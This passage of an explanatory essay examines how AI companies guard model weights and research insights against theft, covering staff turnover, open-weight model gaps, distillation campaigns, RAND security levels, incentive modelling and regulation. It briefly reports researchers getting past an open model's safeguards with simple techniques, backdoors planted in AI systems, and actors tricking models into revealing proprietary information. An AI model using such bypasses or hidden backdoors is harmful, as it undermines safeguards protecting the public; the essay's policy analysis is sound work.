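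xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of its complaint, writing that it pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. The second version focused on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it for good on June 15. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, so the question alone doesn't suggest they want secrets.

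Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple has filed a similar lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from potential hires. The xAI rulings suggest that such claims are hard to win without evidence that the new employer sought or used particular secrets.

Even if courts can punish researchers for copying files, those who move to a rival will still remember which experiments failed. Suppose each person who knows an unpublished method has an independent 10% chance of moving to a rival each year. If 20 people know it, the chance that at least one of them moves is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If compartments reduce the number to five, the chance falls to 41%. Even if the compartments annoyed those five enough to double each person's chance of moving, it would be 67%, still lower than with 20 people.

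The example shows why a company with ordinary turnover will struggle to keep its know-how secret for long, although not everyone who moves will reveal the method, and a rival may discover it independently. Weights don't have this problem, because nobody can memorize them.

### Ben Horowitz's claim about Chinese nationals

Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, reportedly thinks American labs could never have kept their secrets. His firm's summary of a talk, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), calls secrecy at Google and OpenAI "a delusion" because so many Chinese citizens work there. The wording is the firm's and may not be his. The summary uses the claim to argue for open AI models, a policy that could affect the value of his firm's AI investments.

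The claim is partly right if "secrets" means know-how, since hundreds of people, whatever their nationality, move between these companies and take what they know with them. In the xAI cases, the alleged beneficiary was an American company. Ding's case shows that an employee could take documents for a business in China, but not that Chinese nationals in general are likely to do so. The court also found no proof that he meant to help the Chinese government. None of these cases involves stolen weights.

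A list of defendants is also a poor guide to who is disloyal. If half of the researchers at AI companies were foreign-born and everyone were equally likely to steal, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the first three people accused were all foreign-born. If the share were 70%, the chance would be about one in three. Investigators may also look harder at people from some countries, which would make the list even less representative.

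The same caution applies to the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 over a hidden recording device, who hasn't been convicted of anything. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he is a Saudi citizen who had lived in the United States for more than ten years, and that his arrest set off a debate about foreign staff. Earlier that year, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had called foreign hires a "national strategic asset".

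A foreign government may find it easier to threaten someone whose parents live under its control, but that doesn't make the person less loyal. A company can respond by offering help and by making sure that no one acting alone can copy the weights. It also has to watch for impostors. Anthropic said in its stock market filing, which Constantin quotes, that people "seeking employment under false identities" have targeted the company. A ban on Chinese nationals would not stop a spy posing as an American, or one who is American. Two of the known Los Alamos spies, Hall and Greenglass, were born in New York.

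## How long does keeping the weights secret matter?

Protecting a model's weights keeps its capabilities from others only until someone else builds or publishes an equally capable model. If that takes six months, a thief who copies the weights on the first day gets those capabilities at most six months early, and one who copies them after four months gets them at most two months early. A company deciding how much to spend on secrecy therefore needs to know how soon others will match the model without theft.

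### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit the value of stolen weights, because a thief could download an open model for free instead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models on an index that scores old and new models on the same scale. For each open model, it measures the time from the first day customers could use a closed model with an equal or higher score to the day the open model's weights became public.

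On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By December 3 nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops. If a new leading open model came out every 100 days and each was 64 days behind on release, the gap would range from 64 to 164 days and average 114. The current frontier may also stay ahead of open models for longer than past ones. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, and no open model has reached that yet.

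Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests in a general index. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* uses Epoch's index of hacking ability. AISI ran its own hacking tests in July and again in December, the second time for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an estimate by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body.

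| When | Open model | Ability tested | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| January–May 2026 | The best at each time | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release | Raschka |
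| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months at release | AISI |

The last figure is the time from the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June to the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks.

The size of the lead depends a lot on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models. Raschka's method put Kimi K3 95 days behind. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months, partly because he thought the model probably did better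 on benchmarks than in practical use. Two months is therefore the low end of the range, and four to seven months is a better guide for hacking.

Open models are keeping up with the frontier but show little sign of being about to catch it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 in July 2026, and has broadly held since. Thezvi adds that "the months are denser now", meaning that each brings more progress, so a gap of the same length covers a larger difference in ability.

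All of these measurements start when customers can first use the closed model. Its developer has the weights before then, so a thief who steals them before the release gains more time than the published gap.

The gap also depends on companies choosing to publish their weights. In August, Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, said it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing weights altogether, everyone else would have to wait much longer.

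### What a competitor would gain

A stolen model can lose its commercial value quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's flagship until June 2026. Axios reports that by mid-July Kimi K3 ranked above it in a broad comparison of text answers and cost 40% less. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, planned to publish the model's weights on July 27. A company that had stolen Opus 4.8 would have been selling a lower-ranked product, and couldn't have told customers what it was.

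If the company had instead stolen Fable 5.1 on the day it was released and needed a month to get it running well, it would have had about five weeks to sell access before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A short gap also reduces the research slowdown worth accepting for security. The company in the earlier example, with a six-month lead and a 2% monthly risk of theft, could accept a slowdown of up to 11% in exchange for perfect protection. If its lead were 64 days, the limit would be just under 4%, again leaving misuse aside.

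On the other hand, the defense has to hold for less time. At 10 GB a day, copying a one-terabyte file out of a data center takes 100 days, and by then an open model may be as good. If the risk of theft is constant, a defense with an 80 to 90% chance of holding off a state for two years has a 95 to 97% chance of holding it off for any given six months.

But a company always has a newer model to protect. A state with lasting access to its network could steal each model as soon as it was finished and never fall behind. The gap therefore limits the value of a single theft much more than the value of repeated thefts.

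### What distillation can copy

To distill a strong model, a developer sends it a very large number of requests, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused actors based mostly in China of doing this on an industrial scale. He wrote in a memo that they used proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricked models into revealing proprietary information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

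On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. The agencies alleged that the companies had used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies also believed the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and that the campaigns had narrowed the gap with American models and reduced research and computing costs.

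China responded the next day (Associated Press, 2026). It had already set out its position in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that the practice was widespread in both countries. Both statements could be true, but China would need the second as a defense only if the first were false.

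The token counts don't show how much distillation contributed. Developers train on trillions of tokens, and 10 billion copied ones would make up only 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token training run. But a developer can use copied answers late in training, when a fairly small number of good examples can change a model's behavior a lot, so the agencies may be right about the importance of distillation.

Distilling a model is less useful to a copier than having its weights. The copier still needs a capable model of its own and enough chips to train it. It can't start until it can send requests to the stronger model, so it can't distill a model that the developer uses only internally. The developer can also close suspicious accounts, whereas someone with the weights can generate as many answers as their chips allow. Someone with the weights can also read the probability the model gives to every possible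 next token, which makes distillation work better.

It is also hard to copy a skill from a model that refuses to demonstrate it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than in other areas. Closed developers block many hacking requests, so anyone copying their models' answers would have collected few good examples. This protection is temporary, because a developer can teach the same skill in other ways. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practice finding security flaws in controlled environments, and Axios reports that it then scored higher than Fable 5 on a test of this skill.

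Distillation can therefore give a well-equipped competitor much of what it would want from stolen weights. But it would do little for a criminal group that can't train a large model, or for a state that wants the newest hacking abilities immediately.

### Why insights are harder to contain than a file

A competitor can also learn how the model was made. In RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such knowledge. Six of these were not in RAND's earlier work on weights, including reading over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, and learning secrets from former staff.

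Unlike the weights file, an insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories at the same time. Experts told RAND that even a major idea such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Many people also have to know a method before the company can use it, and outsiders can sometimes work it out from the finished product.

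RAND defines five insight security levels, which correspond to the same classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each insight level builds on the protections for weights at the same level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders on key devices | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, secure messaging, exit procedures | Minimal |
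| ISL3 | Criminal groups, insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring of staff behavior | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | States' standard operations | Research rooms without wireless internet, travel rules, reviews of staff publications | Likely to reshape the organization |
| ISL5 | States' top-priority operations | No remote work, nobody in more than one of the top compartments, living quarters on site | Security comes before keeping systems running |

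Protecting insights would probably slow research more than protecting the weights, because it depends heavily on compartmentalizing information. It would restrict almost everyone who does research, while protecting weights at the highest level would mainly restrict the small groups that handle the file.

The levels are based on the judgment of 20 experts at a workshop in May 2025. They rated each attack as feasible or not for each class of attacker, and RAND turned the totals into a five-point scale. The experts thought even amateurs could use several routes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth adopting, though both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive.

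Insights can save a competitor a lot of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor that obtained a year's worth of the leader's methods could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. How long an insight stays useful varies from weeks to years.

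### Is it worth guarding the weights if the insights leak?

A leak of training methods makes the weights less valuable to a competitor with plenty of chips. Suppose such a company would need six months to match a model on its own, but only three if it knew the methods. Once the methods leak, stealing the weights saves it three months instead of six.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some insights may be more strategically valuable than any single model, because a thief can use them to build several generations of models. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead of China therefore can't rely on guarding weights alone, particularly when researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them.

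Criminal groups and small states could rarely afford to train a frontier model with known methods, but they might well rent enough chips to run a stolen one. Guarding the weights keeps the model from them until somebody releases the weights of an equally good one, even if every other leading company already knows how to build it.

The weights are also cheaper to guard than the insights. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights against standard state operations but its insights only against opportunistic professionals. Brundage's proposal to protect the most important weights but not most insights follows the same reasoning, and it makes sense for a company whose main concern is misuse.

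A more pessimistic article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for a time when everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Events since April 2026 partly support this view, because anyone can now download a model that does about as well as Mythos 5 on some hacking tests. But governments and companies need time to prepare, and an early leak of the weights would leave them less of it.

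### What a few months can be worth

Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of a valuable delay. In April 2026, Anthropic gave trusted defenders limited access to the model, and they used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that an open-weight model had similarly strong abilities. If someone had posted Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws when the defenders did.

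The head start was less complete than it sounds, because flaws must still be fixed after they are found, and users then have to install the fixes. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Another closed model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights on its own servers and could still refuse requests and close accounts, so releasing the model shortened the defenders' head start much less than publishing the weights would have.

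A thief can use stolen weights immediately without the developer's safeguards, but this advantage disappears once an open model is equally capable. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test its safeguards. An attacker who finds GLM-5.3 capable enough no longer has a reason to steal Mythos Preview.

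The most dangerous abilities usually appear first in closed frontier models, so each generation gives thieves a new reason to steal. In December AISI reported that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 had completed its hardest simulated network. OpenAI's two Astra models had already broken into Zero Energy, which AISI had called its hardest a week earlier. Someone who stole GPT-6.2 Astra now would probably get hacking abilities that no open model offers. Open models may have those abilities in six months, but OpenAI will probably have a stronger model by then.

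A thief could also use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research. Suppose the model lets the thief work r times as fast as it could with the best model otherwise available, until an equally good one appears G months later. The thief then gains (r − 1) × G months of progress. If the gap is five months, a thief working 20% faster gains one month, and a thief working twice as fast gains five.

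Nobody knows the value of r. It is probably close to 1 for a thief with few chips, because running the stolen model takes up chips that the thief's researchers need for experiments. It should rise as models do more of the work of AI research. Once an open model is as good as the stolen one, r falls to 1 and the stolen model gives no further advantage, but the thief keeps the months it has already gained.

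## Can one company afford this alone, or must governments act?

A leading AI company can probably afford defenses against criminals by itself. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place without waiting for others and at a reasonable cost. These safeguards are designed to stop criminals and corporate spies, but not states. Anthropic warned that higher levels might cost much more, and that some of the protections it had planned might be impossible without collective action.

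Defending against states is harder to justify commercially, because the company pays for the defense while much of the harm from a theft falls on others. Nevo describes a related case, in which a foreign government plants a backdoor in an AI system to use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to prevent it. A competitor that spends less on security can also move faster and win customers.

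### Two companies, one decision

Suppose companies A and B sell equally good models. Each has a 20% chance per year of having its weights stolen, and a lockdown would cut this to 5%. A theft costs the company $40 billion and everyone outside the two companies $160 billion, for example through cyberattacks. A lockdown costs $4 billion a year in equipment, staff and slower work. A company that locks down alone also loses $6 billion of business to its rival. These figures are invented to show how the incentives work.

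| Who locks down | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $8 billion | $8 billion | $64 billion | $80 billion |
| Only A | $12 billion | $2 billion | $40 billion | $54 billion |
| Only B | $2 billion | $12 billion | $40 billion | $54 billion |
| Both | $6 billion | $6 billion | $16 billion | $28 billion |

Whatever B does, A saves money by not locking down. A lockdown reduces A's expected losses from theft by $6 billion a year (15% of $40 billion), but it also costs A $4 billion directly and leaves it $6 billion worse off in its competition with B, for a total of $10 billion. B faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company locks down and each loses $8 billion, although each would lose only $6 billion if both locked down.

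A shared requirement solves the problem because neither company can win business by being less secure. Each then pays $4 billion to save $6 billion. But each could still gain $4 billion by secretly ignoring the requirement, so the government has to inspect and punish. If inspectors caught every violation, a fine of just over $4 billion a year would be enough to deter this. If they caught half, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion.

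Companies might also oppose a rule that benefits the public. If a theft cost a company only $20 billion, a joint lockdown would save each company $3 billion but cost it $4 billion. Both companies would prefer no rule, even though the rule would save everyone else $48 billion.

The example leaves out a thief's ability to choose the easier target. If only A locks down, B's risk may rise and the public may gain less than the table shows. The example also leaves out foreign companies, which an American rule wouldn't bind and which could win some of the business that A and B lose by slowing down.

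### What each remedy would change

In the example, a company will lock down voluntarily if the total cost to it is less than $6 billion. Publicly funded research could bring the cost below that by producing better tools. If the tools halved both the direct cost and the lost business, a lockdown would cost $5 billion, and both companies would choose it. This is part of the reasoning behind Nevo's proposed national sprint, which would develop the tools without forcing companies to use them. The main objection is that the research may take years, and companies may still find the tools too inconvenient.

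Access to classified threat reports could change a company's estimate of its risk. If A learned that its annual risk without a lockdown was 40% instead of 20%, a lockdown would save it $14 billion and be worth paying for on its own, without government help. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, wants the government to give AI companies threat assessments and specialized help. But a company that understands the threat perfectly still has no financial reason to count the harm to everyone else. Intelligence agencies may also hold back details to protect their sources, and many AI researchers can't hold a clearance.

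Shared standards, such as the SL5 draft, save each company from designing its own defenses and make it easier to compare companies' security. Any requirement would also depend on such a standard, because inspectors need criteria to check companies against. But a company can abandon a voluntary standard when it becomes expensive.

Mandatory minimum security levels address the competitive problem most directly. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, political scientist Arnold (2025) proposes three tiers. Low-risk models would face almost no rules. Developers of intermediate models would have to undergo safety evaluations and keep sensitive assets such as weights secret. The government would treat the most dangerous models as state secrets, and they would run in government-audited data centers staffed by people with security clearances. Arnold thinks federal money should help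 pay for this.

Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, also wants a requirement. Faisal reports that she sees a mismatch between what the labs say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security. Opponents reply that companies already have strong reasons to protect their models and that regulation would slow innovation. But in the two-company example, a company facing a $40 billion loss still chose not to lock down, which suggests those reasons may not be enough.

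A better objection is that regulators may not know what to require. RAND's security levels are based on expert judgment, and nobody has demonstrated SL5. A fixed list of measures could also become outdated while companies continued to spend money on it. Regulators could partly avoid this by requiring companies to withstand realistic test attacks. Nevo proposes that American intelligence agencies run such tests every three months, using insider credentials and previously unknown software flaws.

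A government-run project could pay for security that no company would buy and use powers that no company has. But governments lose secrets too, as the theft of 22 million American personnel records shows. A government project could also exclude foreign researchers and put a very powerful technology under the control of a few officials. The summary of Ladish's talk in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* favors a partnership between government and companies but warns that government involvement has its own risks.

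These remedies can also work together, because research makes a minimum level of security cheaper to meet, and the minimum gives companies a reason to use the research. A government-run project is much harder to reverse, so it makes sense mainly if the other measures fail or a model becomes too dangerous for a private company to hold.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a lockdown in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within a few years. He thought a state that stole the weights of an AI capable of automating AI research could immediately use them to speed up its own research, even if it had been far behind. America would then lose its lead and the time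 it would need to make the technology safe.

Aschenbrenner recognized that a security measure that slowed research by 10% might harm a company competing with other American labs. But if every lab accepted the same slowdown, the country would keep progressing at 90% speed instead of losing its whole advantage to theft. He called the problem a "tragedy of the commons", in which each company reasonably avoids the slowdown and all of them end up worse off.

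His comparison assumes that a lockdown works perfectly and that everything leaks without one, but the conclusion can still hold under milder assumptions. With a 2% monthly risk of a theft that erases the lead, a company two months ahead of an American rival could accept a slowdown of only about 3.6% over a year. The United States could accept about 22% if it were 12 months ahead of China. A 10% slowdown would therefore be too much for the company but worthwhile for the country.

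He argued for starting early because secure data centers take years to develop, and because a company loses less research time if it tightens security gradually than if the government forces it to do everything in a crisis. He also thought companies could already do much better without government help, and pointed to trading firms that protect valuable ideas a person could explain in an hour.

Aschenbrenner thought companies would need the government's help to stop a determined state from stealing weights, because the government can vet staff more thoroughly, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the NSA's expertise. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that even if a company ran a crash security program, China could probably steal AGI weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. This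 is one person's judgment, and Aschenbrenner gave no calculation to support it.

Aschenbrenner's historical example supports secrecy better than it supports government control. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard had pressed him to keep them secret, and no law required it. In early 1941, a German physicist made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The German scientists couldn't check this against Fermi's secret results, so they chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project. Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered.

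### How his argument has fared

Aschenbrenner was right that the companies were not on track to stop states. The reviews reported in December 2026, two and a half years after he wrote, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. But his description of their security as little better than a startup's is out of date. Constantin reports that in August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

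His claim that China was not yet making its greatest effort also looks reasonable. Lohn (2026) told a U.S. congressional commission in April that China's motives for stealing AI were limited until recently but are growing. The newest models give an advantage in hacking, and China couldn't test Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without stealing it. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of software flaws they have recently found, which give China another reason to break in.

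Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by about June 2026. Nobody has shown publicly that this happened. He also expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and open models to fall much further behind. Instead, the best Chinese open models trail by a few months. This small gap is weak evidence that breakthroughs leaked as he predicted, because distillation and good research in China could also help explain it.

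The government has become more involved, for example by briefly restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. But it has not taken over frontier development or built the heavily guarded data centers he wanted.

### Why Andreessen said OpenAI should be nationalized

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, used a similar description of the labs to argue nearly the opposite. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (Hetzner, 2024) describes a public dispute in March 2024 between Andreessen and Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest investors. Khosla had defended OpenAI's decision to publish less of its research.

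Andreessen replied that if AGI was like the atomic bomb, OpenAI should have security like the Manhattan Project's. He thought its security was so poor that a spy could bribe cleaners to plug devices into laptops, and assumed China was already downloading the labs' research and code every night. He wrote, "The conclusion is obvious: OpenAI must be immediately nationalized."

He was trying to show that people who compared AI to nuclear weapons should either accept nationalization or give up both the comparison and their case for secrecy. He didn't want nationalization himself. He was criticizing closed development and the people he called "AI authoritarians".

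Aschenbrenner quoted the same passage a few months later, but he accepted the comparison and saw the labs' poor security as a reason to involve the government. Arnold later borrowed the phrase "swiss cheese" to argue for military-grade protection. Both used Andreessen's description of the labs to support the kind of policy he was mocking.

He leaves out the options between nationalization and openness. Private companies run most American nuclear power plants under government security rules, and private contractors build secret weapons. A government could likewise require AI companies to protect their weights without owning the companies. Someone can also support guarding a dangerous model for a few months without thinking it is as destructive as a bomb.

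Andreessen was largely right that a capable state could get into the labs, but there is still no public evidence of nightly downloads. The labs haven't been nationalized, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still keep the weights of their best models closed. Open models have stayed close behind, which supports his doubts about how long secrecy can protect an advantage. But a delay of months can still give defenders time to fix security flaws.

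### What the law requires for weights

None of the main rules in California, New York or the European Union sets a minimum level on RAND's scale.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. But the company decides how strong the protection should be, so it could comply by describing defenses that would stop criminals but not nation-states.

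The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state. The theft of weights counts as one if it results in death or injury, so a theft that hurt nobody might not count. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed broadening the definition to include any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights. Reporting every theft would warn governments and competitors, although companies can't report thefts they never discover.

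New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly requires companies to publish frameworks, and it requires faster incident reports. The maximum fine under both laws starts at $1 million per violation. That is far less than the $4 billion saving in the two-company example, so the laws probably influence companies more through publicity than through fines.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models. Signatories must say which attackers their defenses are meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. The code also lists protections for weights, such as encrypting stored copies and recording where they are. The attackers it names are close to those SL3 is meant to stop, but the code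 doesn't require SL3 certification or protection against a top-priority state operation.

Recent measures in Washington have focused more on distillation than on stolen weights. The Next Web reports that an April 2026 White House memo told federal departments to share intelligence about distillation with American developers and help them improve their defenses. The memo doesn't bind the companies. A House bill from the same month, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the government identify foreign entities that copy models through improper queries. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the White House specify which legal powers it would use to punish these entities. Even a strict law against distillation would not make companies guard their weights better.

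Another bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, addresses the problem more directly. The bill, which Arnold supported in 2025, would have the NSA write a security playbook for highly sensitive AI systems. The playbook could help companies prepare for attacks by states, but on its own it would be only advice and would not solve the competitive problem.

Congress could also weaken the state rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft based on a federal proposal called the Frontier Act. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

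### How the companies' promises have changed

With no legal minimum, protection against theft by states depends largely on what companies choose to promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), one of the stronger promises, required the company to protect a model's weights at least against theft by states if the model could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic said it believed the safeguards the policy required were achievable with enough investment and planning.

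Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that SL4 now appears only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also removed language implying that it would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It kept its commitment to the ASL-3 protections already in place.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose influence over safety. It also cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. This judgment supports dropping a promise to reach SL5 alone, but it is a weaker reason for dropping SL4.

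The old promise was also less firm than it looked. Williams and Freund pointed out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They thought the company was unlikely to pause anyway, and on balance they preferred an honest statement of its limits over a promise it wouldn't keep. But they worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and thought that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

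The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that if Anthropic's recommendations describe what the industry needs to do to stay safe, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. For some risks, Anthropic could correctly answer that its own restraint wouldn't make the industry safe. That answer doesn't apply to theft, because a thief who takes Anthropic's weights can misuse them no matter how well its competitors guard theirs.

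Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model if necessary to contain catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a good case for safety and Anthropic's protections are weaker. If just one competitor adopts a better measure at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

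Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' security resembles an offer by company A to lock down if B does. Such an offer can solve the two-company problem if each can check what the other is doing. But when several companies are closely matched, one careless competitor releases Anthropic from its promise. Checking is also hard because companies have good reasons to hide the details of their security. A government inspector could see those details without giving them to competitors.

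Other companies promised less from the start. Nevo wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which doesn't protect against criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may do more than they promised, but outsiders can't hold them to the extra measures.
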